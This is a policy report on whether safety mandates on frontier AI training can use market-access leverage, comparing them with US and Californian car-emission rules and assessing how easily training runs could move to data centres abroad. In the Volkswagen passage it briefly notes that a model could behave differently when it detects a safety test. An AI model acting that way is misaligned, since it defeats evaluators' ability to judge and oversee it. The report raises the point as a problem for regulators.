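# Market access and the risk of relocation in mandates on frontier AI training

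## What does it mean to regulate the training of an AI model?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Few companies build them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted as part of an EU code of practice for AI developers, assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would fall under it. Governments in Europe and the United States have begun to regulate these companies. Some researchers and legislators want to go further and require developers to show that a model is safe before training, using or releasing it.

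A country with a large market can require companies to follow its rules if they want to sell there, a power known as market access leverage. US emission limits, for example, applied to every new car sold in the country, whether it was built in Michigan or Japan. But a developer can train a model in one country and offer it to users in another, so a strict rule on training might change how companies build their models, or it might only lead them to train elsewhere.

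### From chips to users

Making a frontier model requires a data centre, a building with thousands of specialised chips wired together to work on a single computation. The developer feeds them a huge body of text and computer code and has the model predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). When a prediction is wrong, the chips slightly adjust the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. They work through trillions of tokens over weeks or months, and the whole computation is called a training run. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, pointed out that this simple objective produces models with very broad abilities, some of them dangerous and hard to foresee. They concluded that governments should oversee development as well as the finished model.

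A training run produces a file of weights. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, defines weights as the numerical parameters that scale the signals passing between the neurons of a network. At two bytes per weight, a model with 400 billion weights takes up about 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The file can therefore be carried across a border, even though the data centre that produced it cannot.

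An operator serves a model by loading its weights onto chips and running them to answer users. A model can be trained in one country, served from a data centre in a second, and used in a third. Most leading developers keep their weights private and serve the model through a chatbot or through a connection that other companies build into their software. Others publish the weights. Anyone can then download and run such an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Developers also use their own models inside the company, for instance to write code or build the next model. This is called internal deployment, and the public does not see it.

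### Measuring a training run

Whoever writes a law on frontier models has to define them, preferably so that a developer can tell in advance whether the law will apply. The usual yardstick is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. (The same letters often stand for operations per second, a measure of speed; here they mean a plain count.) A common approximation is:

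training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the weights. The six arises because each weight takes part in roughly two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, while the model makes its prediction, and in roughly four more while the chips work out the correction. Take an invented model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

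If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 10,000 chips need about 104 days for that. The formula is also consistent with the European Commission's *General FAQ*, which gives 10²³ FLOP as typical for a model with one billion parameters trained on a large dataset. By the formula, that dataset would hold about 17 trillion tokens.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk", so the invented model would qualify. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set the threshold for its reporting duty at 10²⁶ FLOP, so that duty would not have applied to the same model.

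Counting training compute in practice is more complicated than applying the formula. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) generally asks developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. A developer that generates 100 artificial training samples with a model and keeps the best 10 has to count the compute used to generate all 100, unless the samples are public. The count excludes compute used for safety testing, failed experiments, and training a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. The Commission allows estimates to be off by up to 30 percent, partly because developers sometimes have to make them before training ends.

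Compute appeals to lawmakers mainly because a developer can estimate it before a training run begins and because it is easy to measure and verify, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI. The main concern in the paper is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. As training methods improve, developers can train a dangerous model while staying under the threshold. The threshold can also cover too many models. The drafters of the EU code cited estimates that hundreds would pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years.

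### What a safety mandate would demand, and when

In this report, a safety mandate is a legal duty on a developer to show that a model meets a safety standard before training, using or releasing it. In 2023, before any of today's frontier AI laws had passed, Anderljung and colleagues outlined what the standard might contain. Developers would test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, and for how well people can control it. Outside experts would also examine the model. The assessed risk would determine whether the developer could release it, and with what restrictions, if any. To enforce the standard, they considered requiring licences for the deployment and "potentially the development" of frontier models.

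The timing of the duty changes what a developer can prove. Before training there is no model to test, so the developer can offer only a forecast based on earlier models and planned compute, with a plan for testing during the run and protecting the weights from theft. Anderljung and colleagues listed risk assessments at this stage among practices that were still emerging. There is the least evidence at this stage, but refusing permission to train does the most good, since nobody can steal or misuse a model that does not exist.

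Before internal deployment, testers have a working model to examine, but no customer has bought access to it. A duty at this stage addresses what the model might do inside the company's own systems and what employees might do with it. Before release, the developer has its fullest evidence about the model, and the regulator can use the familiar method of restricting market access. But a check at release comes too late if someone has already copied the weights or the model has already done damage in the laboratory.

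Timing can matter a great deal under European law. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. But developers of the most capable models that reach the market must also address risks from development.

### Does any law require proof of safety?

The frontier AI laws enacted so far are milder than a safety mandate. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and found four recurring duties: write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the model's risks and take measures against them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarizes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as resting on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's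 law as leaving companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims. Illinois also requires independent audits, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

None of this specifies how safe a model must be. Under California's SB 53, a company could declare that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks them unimportant, and still comply, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. New York came closer to setting a standard. Its bill, as the legislature first passed it, prohibited deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). An amendment signed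 in March 2026 then brought New York into line with California, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*.

The EU has gone furthest. *Article 55* of its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. The code of practice offers one way to comply. A developer that signs it promises to proceed with development, sale or use only if the model's risks are acceptable, and to send regulators a detailed justification before the model goes on the market. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, run its own evaluations, require a recall and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

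That looks a lot like proof of safety, with the major caveat that each developer writes its own criteria for what counts as acceptable. The code is also voluntary, and a company may show compliance by other means. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, written after June 2026, says that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. That seems right for the American states but may be too harsh for Europe, where much depends on whether the Commission will reject a justification it finds weak.

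The US government can already hold back a model without any such law. In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to delay another. ARI called this a de facto licensing scheme, though there was no published standard for developers to meet. A draft Senate bill would create a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026). A safety mandate in the full sense is therefore still a proposal, so evidence on how companies would react to one has to come from milder AI rules and from strict rules in other industries.

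A full mandate might also be a technology-forcing rule, one that requires performance existing technology cannot yet deliver, as American car emission limits did in the 1970s. Nobody has a settled method for proving a frontier model safe, and the EU code treats the search for one as unfinished.

### Rules on products and rules on processes

A product rule sets what a product must be like when it is sold, while a process rule sets how the maker must produce it. A limit on tailpipe emissions is a product rule. An inspector can check compliance by putting a car on a test stand and measuring its exhaust, without knowing anything about the factory. A cap on solvent fumes in the factory's paint shop is a process rule, and inspecting the finished car can't show whether the maker obeyed it. A government can still refuse entry to cars from factories that exceed the cap, but it then has to send inspectors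 abroad or rely on someone else's records.

Rules for frontier models include both product rules and process rules. A limit on how much help a released model may give to someone planning a biological attack is a product rule, and testers can check it from any country where the developer serves the model. Duties to protect the weights during the training run and to obtain permission before it starts are process rules. Testing the model may not show whether the developer followed them, because two models could answer every question identically even if only one developer had protected its weights.

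The comparison with cars is imperfect. The GW Regulatory Studies Center observes that general-purpose AI is more of a service than a product. A developer that hosts its own model can change it overnight, which a carmaker cannot do to cars already on the road. Tests of the finished model can also miss a dangerous ability until someone finds the right way to draw it out, so a regulator may want training records even if it only aims to judge the product.

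### Comply, relocate or withdraw

A company that faces a strict rule can comply with it, either everywhere or only in the market that imposes it. It can relocate, moving its training or the whole company to a country with weaker rules while still selling in the stricter market. Or it can withdraw, by not offering a model in the strict market or by releasing it there later. Relocation avoids only rules that depend on where the company or its chips are. If a rule applies to the sale of a model, a developer that trains abroad still has to comply or withdraw and lose its customers in that market.

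Even a perfectly enforced rule on sales would not fully protect a country from models that are never offered there. A criminal abroad can use such a model to break into a hospital's computers, and anyone can download an open-weight model from a foreign server. Car regulators hardly faced this problem, because a car too dirty for the American market polluted the air somewhere else. When a developer withdraws from a country, the regulator can lose its leverage over the company without eliminating the risk from its models.

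How much AI training a government can regulate depends on its jurisdictional hook, the fact that brings conduct under its law. A government can regulate on the basis of sale or service, which covers any developer that offers a model to users in its territory. The EU does this wherever the developer is based, according to Chambers' *Navigating the EU's AI Act*. A government can also regulate by place of training, which covers training runs in data centres on its territory, or by nationality, which covers its own companies wherever they train. If the hook is computing hardware, it sets conditions on the supply or rental of chips, as a Californian bill vetoed in 2024 would have done through duties on compute providers. A developer can avoid a rule based on place by building a data centre abroad, and a rule based on sales by leaving the market, but neither step changes its chip supplier or its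 nationality.

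## How did US and Californian car rules bind makers everywhere?

US limits on car exhaust apply to cars sold in the United States, so a carmaker in Japan or Germany can still build dirtier cars for other countries. Federal law allowed California to set stricter limits for its own market, which other states could then copy. California's rules therefore depended on Congress, which has begun to withdraw that permission.

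### What the Clean Air Act prohibits

The federal rules rest on the Clean Air Act of 1963 and its later amendments. Section 203, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, prohibits a manufacturer from selling a new vehicle, or offering it for sale, unless a certificate of conformity covers it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues these certificates for vehicles that meet its emission limits. The section also prohibits anyone, including a private buyer, from importing a new vehicle that no certificate covers. Both prohibitions apply regardless of where the factory is or who owns it.

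Congress settled on this wording in 1970. The earlier version had also banned manufacturing non-complying vehicles for sale, and it had covered imports only if they were "for sale or resale". The 1970 amendments removed the ban on manufacturing and extended the rule to all imports. After that, a company could build an uncertified car without breaking this rule, as long as it did not bring the car to market.

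Customs officials must refuse entry to a vehicle that breaks the rule. Regulations may let them release it to the owner under a bond, a financial guarantee, while it is modified to meet the limits. If they finally refuse it, the owner has ninety days to export it before customs disposes of it. Customs may not dispose of it in a way that leads to its sale to an American consumer, so a rejected car cannot reach the road through a government auction. According to EPA's *Learn About Importing Vehicles and Engines*, the import requirements also apply to used vehicles, with some temporary exemptions for uses such as racing and display.

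Exports follow the same logic in reverse. A car built in Michigan solely for export, and labelled that way, has to meet the standards of the country that will receive it if those differ from the American ones. An American factory therefore gains little by moving abroad to serve a country with looser limits, because it can already build to those limits at home. A maker that moves abroad and keeps selling to Americans gains nothing either, at least as far as exhaust is concerned. (On the wording of the section, a car bound for a country with no standards at all stays under the American ones, which leaves a small incentive to move.)

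### Testing the car instead of the factory

To get a certificate, a manufacturer submits a vehicle, and the EPA either tests it or has the manufacturer test it. Technicians put the car on rollers, drive it through a fixed pattern of speeds and stops, and collect the exhaust to measure how many grams of each pollutant it emits per mile. A car that emits 30 grams of carbon monoxide over 7.5 miles averages 4 grams a mile, so it would fail a limit of 3.4 grams a mile.

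Pollution controls wear out, so a new car that passes an emissions test might fail after a few years. Section 206, also in the U.S. Code, requires the EPA to adjust test results to reflect the vehicle's whole useful life. A manufacturer can measure how fast emissions rise by driving a test car for many miles. But if a company expects to sell no more than 300 vehicles a year in the United States, the EPA generally cannot make it run a test vehicle for more than 5,000 miles.

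Since the test measures only the exhaust, the maker can redesign the engine, change the fuel system or clean the exhaust after it leaves the engine, and a car from an old plant in Turin passes on the same terms as one from a new plant in Ohio. The EPA can enter a manufacturer's plant to test vehicles and inspect the records and equipment the company uses for its own tests, but it has no general power to supervise production.

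A certificate lasts at most a year and covers vehicles that nobody has tested individually, so the EPA can test samples of what the company builds. If the samples fail, the EPA can suspend or revoke the certificate, and a suspension stays in force while the manufacturer contests it at a hearing. For heavy vehicles and motorcycles, a manufacturer that misses a limit by an allowed margin can keep its certificate by paying a penalty. This keeps slower companies in the market when a rule requires new technology.

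One part of car certification resembles a safety mandate quite closely. The manufacturer must establish "to the satisfaction of the Administrator" that its emission controls do not themselves create an unreasonable risk to health or safety, so the burden of proof lies with the company, as it would with an AI developer. But certification mostly involves comparing a measured number with a published limit, and frontier AI has no measure equivalent to grams of pollutant per mile.

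Certification also depends on the company shipping the vehicle it described. According to the EPA (2022), Taotao USA and two Chinese manufacturers imported 109,964 motorcycles and recreational vehicles whose catalytic converters did not comply with the certification requirements. A catalytic converter turns pollutants in the exhaust into less harmful gases. In March 2022 a federal court upheld a penalty of $1,601,150. The EPA had established its authority over foreign-made vehicles, but the penalty was less than $15 per vehicle, which an importer might treat as a cost of doing business. Losing a certificate, or having customs turn back the next shipment, would probably hurt more.

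In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during it. Section 203 prohibits such devices, and Volkswagen eventually paid billions of dollars in the United States. But the cars had held certificates for years, and the deception came to light because researchers measured exhaust on the open road. Tests of an AI model can fail in the same way if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

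### Honda and the limits of the 1970s

Congress wrote the 1970 amendments to force new technology. They called for a 90 percent cut in emissions of carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) by the 1975 model year, and a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. The large American carmakers told the EPA they could not meet the deadlines.

Honda, then a small importer better known for motorcycles, could meet the 1975 limits with its CVCC engine, which had a small side chamber next to each cylinder. A spark lit a fuel-rich mixture in the side chamber, and the flame spread into the cylinder, where the mixture was too lean for a spark alone to light reliably. The lean mixture burned slowly and thoroughly, which left less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel, and its lower peak temperature limited nitrogen oxides. The EPA tested the engine in late 1972 and found it met the limits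 without a catalytic converter. Honda then converted a Chevrolet Impala, a large American car with a V8 engine, and it passed too. Toyota, Ford and Chrysler licensed the design, though most of the industry ended up using catalytic converters.

The EPA still postponed the 1975 limits by a year. It did so in 1973, after a federal appeals court told it to reconsider its refusal to grant more time. Congress added further delays, and most of the original targets took effect only around 1980. Honda had shown that the limits were technically achievable for at least one company, but this did not settle whether Detroit's carmakers could convert millions of cars by the deadline. Those carmakers also had factories and workers in many congressional districts.

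The emission limits did not drive importers away. Foreign-built cars grew from about 15 percent of new cars sold in the United States in 1970 to more than a quarter in 1980. Most of that growth came from high petrol prices and the appeal of small Japanese cars, not from the emission rules. A company with less to lose could still leave. Citroën, which sold few cars in America, left in the 1970s after a rule on bumpers conflicted with its height-adjusting suspension.

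Besides wanting access to the American market, Honda faced pressure from regulators at home. The Japanese government modelled its targets on the American limits of 1970, and by 1978 it was enforcing a stricter limit on nitrogen oxides than the United States was. Honda's engine is good evidence that a foreign company will innovate to meet a strict standard in a market it wants to sell in, but it is harder to say how much the American rule contributed and how much the Japanese one did.

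Under the American rules, carmakers could still build dirtier cars for other markets. European companies fitted catalytic converters to cars bound for America but sold versions without them at home, and many kept doing so until European limits tightened around 1990. Makers could not escape the federal rule by building their cars elsewhere, but it applied only to the cars they sold in America.

### California's permission to be stricter

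California regulated car emissions before the federal government did. A 1959 state law called for limits on exhaust, and state agencies developed the country's first vehicle emission standards during the 1960s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025). Congress followed with its own law in 1965. Carmakers now faced the prospect of different rules in every state, and in 1967 Congress prohibited states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles.

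California's delegation negotiated an exception. Section 209 of the Clean Air Act lets the EPA waive the prohibition for any state that had adopted its own standards before 30 March 1966, which only California had done. The state must determine that its standards, taken together, protect health and welfare at least as well as the federal ones. The EPA must then grant the waiver unless it finds that the state's determination is arbitrary, that California does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that the standards conflict with federal requirements on matters such as feasibility and lead time.

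The EPA has rarely refused California a waiver. The Congressional Research Service counts more than 100 approvals since 1967, including permissions for off-road engines and rulings that an existing waiver covered a new Californian rule. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration's Attack* (2026) gives a lower count of more than 75. The EPA's only outright denial came in 2008, when California first tried to limit greenhouse gases from cars. The agency granted that waiver the following year under a new president.

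Congress meant California to serve as a testing ground. In 1967, Senator George Murphy of California argued that the whole country would benefit from the state's research, as Judge Beryl Howell recounted in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* in September 2026. The first federal standards borrowed heavily from California's. In 1988 the state required new cars to carry on-board diagnostics, electronics that detect failing pollution controls, and Congress made them mandatory nationwide two years later.

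Section 177, added in 1977, gave California's rules much more weight by allowing other states to adopt them without asking the EPA, provided that they copy the standards exactly and give manufacturers at least two years' notice. A state can choose the federal standard or the Californian one, but cannot write its own. By May 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards. Together with California, they accounted for about 40 percent of new light-duty vehicle registrations in 2023. California alone makes up roughly 11 percent of the American car market, so the states that copied it more than tripled the sales at stake. The share covered by any single rule is smaller, because many states adopted only some of the rules.

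Dealers in a state that has adopted California's standards can sell new cars only if they are certified to those standards. For years many manufacturers built two versions of a model, one for California and one for the rest of the country. Each state that adopted California's rules made the second version less worthwhile. To get more uniform rules, carmakers agreed in the late 1990s to sell cleaner cars nationwide, under the National Low Emission Vehicle programme, if northeastern states held off from imposing California's requirements, including its demand for electric cars.

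### Does the California effect exist?

The political scientist David Vogel named this pattern the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). Through trade, a large market's strict standards raise standards elsewhere. Vogel contrasted this with the "Delaware effect", a race to the bottom named after the state whose permissive company law attracts corporations from the rest of the country. In his account, whether trade raises or lowers standards depends on what exporters must do to reach the customers they want.

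A company that wants to sell in the strict market has to pay for the cleaner design. Once it has paid, a similar rule at home costs it less than it costs competitors who never exported, so it may lobby for one. Vogel's main example was Germany, whose carmakers sold many cars in the United States and already knew how to meet American limits. They were therefore readier to accept strict European standards in the 1980s than French and Italian makers of small cars, who had little American business.

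The history of American car rules fits this account, but trade explains only part of it. Section 177 let other states adopt California's standards but forbade them to write their own. Many of these states had polluted cities that federal law required them to clean up, so they had their own reason to choose the stricter standards. Most would quite possibly have chosen California's standards even if no carmaker had sold cars across state lines, but they could not have done so without the statute.

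In *Is There a "California Effect" in US Environmental Policymaking?* (2002), Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet tested whether other states followed when California changed how strict its environmental policy was. They measured each state's strictness by the costs companies there bore to control pollution between 1977 and 1994. They found that California played at best a minor role, which is evidence against the idea that it leads American environmental policy in general.

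This weak result is much less informative about cars, because pollution control costs of this kind come largely from rules on factories. A steelworks in Ohio can sell steel in Los Angeles without meeting Californian limits on its chimneys, so California's market gives the steelworks no reason to clean up and Ohio no reason to tighten its rules. The result is roughly what one would expect if market access helps spread product rules but does little to spread process rules. This is an uncomfortable finding for AI, since duties on how a developer trains a model are also process rules.

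The evidence across borders is more favourable. In *Does the "California Effect" Operate Across Borders?* (2012), Richard Perkins and Eric Neumayer studied car emission standards in up to 147 developing countries. Countries that exported more cars and parts to markets with strict standards tended to have stricter standards. This is close to what Vogel predicted, and it concerns the kind of rule at issue here.

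The link could also run the other way, since a country that tightens its rules for its own reasons will then find it easier to sell cars to strict markets. The rules that spread were often not Californian; China and India, for example, based their limits on the European Union's. The study is therefore stronger evidence that strict markets raise their suppliers' standards than that California played a special role. Market size alone may not be enough. The legal scholar Anu Bradford lists several other conditions for the EU's version, the Brussels effect.

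### Congress takes the permission back

For half a century the main threat to California's rules was an unfriendly EPA. The agency withdrew a waiver for greenhouse gas limits in 2019, under President Trump, and restored it in 2022, under President Biden. In February 2025 it tried a more durable method, relabelling three of California's waivers as "rules" and sending them to Congress under the Congressional Review Act. This 1996 law lets Congress cancel new federal rules by simple majority, without the risk of a Senate filibuster.

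Congress used the Congressional Review Act to cancel all three waivers, and Trump signed the resolutions in June 2025. One waiver had allowed California to require that all new cars sold in the state produce zero emissions by 2035, and the other two covered heavy trucks. The EPA had always described its waivers as orders on a single state's request, which the Act does not cover. The Senate's parliamentarian and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, also thought the Act did not apply.

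In February 2026 the EPA then repealed all federal greenhouse gas limits for cars and trucks, and health and environmental groups immediately challenged the repeal in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Public Health Association v. EPA*. Federal limits on smog-causing pollutants remained, along with the certificate and the border checks.

On 12 June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more waivers. Three covered California's older greenhouse gas rules for cars, dating back to the 2009 waiver, and the fourth covered small engines like those in lawnmowers. Guillén (2026), in *EPA sends more California waivers to the GOP buzzsaw*, explained that the older car standards had stopped tightening with the 2025 model year but had no end date. Cancelling them would leave carmakers with no greenhouse gas limits anywhere in the country. The EPA added two waivers for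 ships and harbour craft in July, and four Republican senators introduced resolutions against Californian waivers in August, according to Davidson (2026), in *Senate Republicans join attack on California pollution rule waivers*.

California sued, and on 2 September Judge Howell ruled in its favour. She found that the EPA could not call a waiver a rule when reporting to Congress while denying in court that it had reclassified anything. Her order barred the agency from giving effect to the reclassification of the four waivers, "and other such reclassifications", until further notice (Howell, 2026). A week later, California asked for an order that also named the two maritime waivers (Mealey's, *Calif. Seeks Injunction For 2 Later-Filed EPA Reclassifications In CAA Waiver Suit*, 2026). On 20 October the court paused the case while the government and oil industry groups appealed, according to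 the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. EPA*.

The waivers that Congress has already cancelled are in a weaker position. California and other states are challenging those repeals in a separate lawsuit. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Defends Move to Deny California's Vehicle Emissions Waivers* (2025) quotes the EPA's reply: "California lost a vote in Congress. That does not violate the law." UCLA law professor Ann Carlson thought Howell's reasoning might help California in that lawsuit too, but she warned in Legal Planet's *Judge Smacks Down EPA's Attempt to Revoke Six of California's Waivers* that judges may hesitate to overturn an act of Congress where they would readily overturn an agency's decision.

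California's market stayed as large as ever, but the state's legal authority to set conditions on that market changed, partly because of carmakers. They had complied with Californian rules for decades, but the industry lobbied hard for the 2025 repeals, as Guillén reported. The choice between complying, relocating and withdrawing leaves out lobbying, which may be cheaper than any of them for a company with influence in the capital. Lobbying is also a greater danger to a state than to a national government, and California's AI law lacks even the kind of waiver that supported its car rules.

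In 2023 the largest truck makers signed an agreement with California's air regulator to follow its truck standards even if the state lost the authority to enforce them. After the repeals, Daimler Truck and others went beyond lobbying and sued the regulator. In October 2025 a federal judge in the Eastern District of California granted part of the injunction they wanted (*Daimler Truck North America LLC v. CA Air Resources Board*, 2025).

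## Can frontier AI training be moved to another country?

Developers can probably train in another country, so a safety mandate that applied only to domestic training would be easier to avoid than the American car rules. A developer that already rents enough chips at a foreign site might move its next training run there within weeks. Building a new site abroad takes about two years, and moving the company and its staff could take longer.

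### What does a training run need?

Chips are the largest expense. They sell for tens of thousands of dollars each and demand exceeds supply, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI. New chips can be flown almost anywhere, so a company waiting for a delivery can still choose the country, subject to export licences. Installed chips are harder to move. A current Nvidia rack holds 72 of them, weighs more than a tonne and depends on the building's liquid cooling. A developer moving its training abroad would therefore normally rent chips already there or order new ones.

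Frontier AI training can only move to a country where the developer can get a very large power supply. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, needed 300 megawatts (MW), as much power as 250,000 households use, and its hardware cost $7 billion. By late November 2026, the largest site in Epoch AI's database was Colossus 2, also in Memphis, at 1,246 MW. A developer that leaves can't take its grid connection or data centre with it, so it has to find or build both again.

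Moving training to another country takes time, and the delay matters more than the price of electricity or land. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a 100 MW AI data centre in ten countries for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. An American site would be worth about $10 billion over its life. Opening a year late would reduce that by $543 million, and doubling electricity prices would reduce it by $441 million. Differences in wages and land prices matter little, because most of the money goes on computing equipment that costs about the same everywhere.

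A project takes an estimated 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 months in the United States, and two to three years in most other countries. Germany was the slowest of the ten countries compared. These estimates are rough averages that leave out delays from the 2026 war with Iran. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over one year to about 3.6 years for the large sites that Epoch AI tracks.

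A training run needs very fast connections between its chips, but these come with the data centre, and the connection to the outside world can be slower. The invented model from the start of this report trains on 15 trillion tokens, which take up about 60 terabytes at four bytes each. A link of 100 gigabits per second could carry them to another continent in 80 minutes. Images and video would take longer, but probably days at most. The site also does not have to be near customers, because no user is waiting for an answer during training. According to Fortune (2025), distance was a serious drawback for older services such as online games and share trading, where milliseconds count, and the rise of language models helped bring data centres to Johor in Malaysia.

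Most staff can stay where they are if training moves abroad. Engineers already work remotely to start and monitor training runs and fix their software, and few of the researchers who use a data centre in Texas live near it. A foreign site needs technicians to replace failed parts, but if the site is rented, its owner already employs them.

Security for the model weights is harder to move. A developer that trains abroad must trust the local staff, the owner of the building and the host government not to copy a file worth billions of dollars. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, set out five levels of security for weights in 2024 and judged that no developer could yet reach the highest, which is meant to stop the most capable governments. Improving security at a new site could therefore take longer than installing the chips, and its cost is hard to estimate.

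An overseas data centre may also be attacked, a risk that Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) discusses. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted six months later, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

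### Where are the chips?

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Using customs records, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 ended up there and about 10 percent in China, counting chips China made itself. The American share of new capacity rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China has about 18 percent of the chips by number, but many of them are weak.

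Figures for China are uncertain. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* put China's share at 15 percent in an earlier count, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese data on AI supercomputers as a lower bound, partly because China discloses so little.

The European Union has less than 5 percent, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Europe's publicly reported major AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known large site in operation. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) notes that researchers at Oxford found only 32 countries with data centres suited to advanced AI.

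Data centre electricity use is less geographically concentrated than the chips that frontier training needs. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, with 45 percent in the United States, 25 percent in China and 15 percent in Europe. Other regions can evidently power large data centres, even though they have few of these chips.

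### Large sites outside the United States

A few foreign sites are already big enough for a serious training run. Epoch AI estimates the size of individual sites from satellite images, company statements and other public records. The table draws on its *DayOne Nusajaya*, *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, *Microsoft Narvik Norway*, *CoreWeave Norway* and *Huawei Horinger*, its page for a site in Indonesia, and *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* for an American comparison. It gives computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work.

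The last column, calculated from those estimates, gives the time each site would need for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, a frontier model from July 2025. The calculation assumes that the run uses the whole site and that each H100-equivalent sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the rate used for the invented model.

| Site | Power for chips | H100-equivalents | Status | Time for the run |
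|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | Operating | 10 days |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | Operating | 14 days |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 473 MW | 584,000 | Operating, full size since about October 2026 | 25 days |
| Stargate UAE, first two buildings | 200 MW | 253,000 | Built, being tested in December 2026 | 57 days |
| Stargate UAE, complete | 1,000 MW | 2,021,000 | Projected for January 2028 | 7 days |
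| Narvik, Norway | 92 MW | 265,000 | Projected for late 2026 | 55 days |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 170 MW | 81,000 | Operating | 179 days |
| DayOne Batam, Indonesia | 72 MW | 84,000 | Operating since April 2026 | 172 days |
| CoreWeave, southern Norway | 42 MW | 51,000 | Operating | 284 days |

These times are optimistic, because a site's owner may have divided the chips among several customers or never connected them all for a single job. Developers may also now be training much larger models, and a run ten times the size would occupy Nusajaya for about eight months. Still, the table suggests that a developer could have repeated in Malaysia the largest known run of mid-2025, if it could rent the site.

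Nusajaya shows how fast a foreign site can grow. Land clearing began in June 2023. The first 50 MW were running by the end of 2024, 240 MW by January 2026 and 473 MW by October. Epoch AI inferred the October figure from images taken in spring, when the final buildings looked nearly complete. On 27 November it ranked the site fifth in the world by power, but a Meta site had pushed Nusajaya out of the top five by the end of the month. Epoch does not know who owns the chips.

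The largest project abroad is in the UAE. In May 2025, the US and UAE presidents unveiled plans for a 5,000 MW campus in Abu Dhabi (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). At full capacity, it could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026). By December 2026, the developer had finished the first two buildings and was preparing to bring them into service (Telecompaper, *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*). It was also about to deliver a 100 MW data centre in the emirate of Ajman (Nagraj, *UAE–US AI Campus*, 2026), which Epoch noted was more than a year late.

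War has changed the plans for the rest. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the UAE would probably spread the campus over several locations, with air defences and some buildings underground. G42, the company in charge, said work was going ahead as planned. In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain plans more than 6,000 MW and says it is on schedule, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (الاقتصادية, 2026).

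India's planned data centres are also large compared with its existing capacity. Google's three planned sites near Visakhapatnam would have a capacity of 2,500 MW, more than the 2,200 MW in the whole country in 2025, according to The India Forum (2026). The conglomerate Reliance has proposed another 1,000 MW at Jamnagar, as Business Today's *From Mumbai to Jamnagar, India's data centre map is rapidly expanding* (2026) reports.

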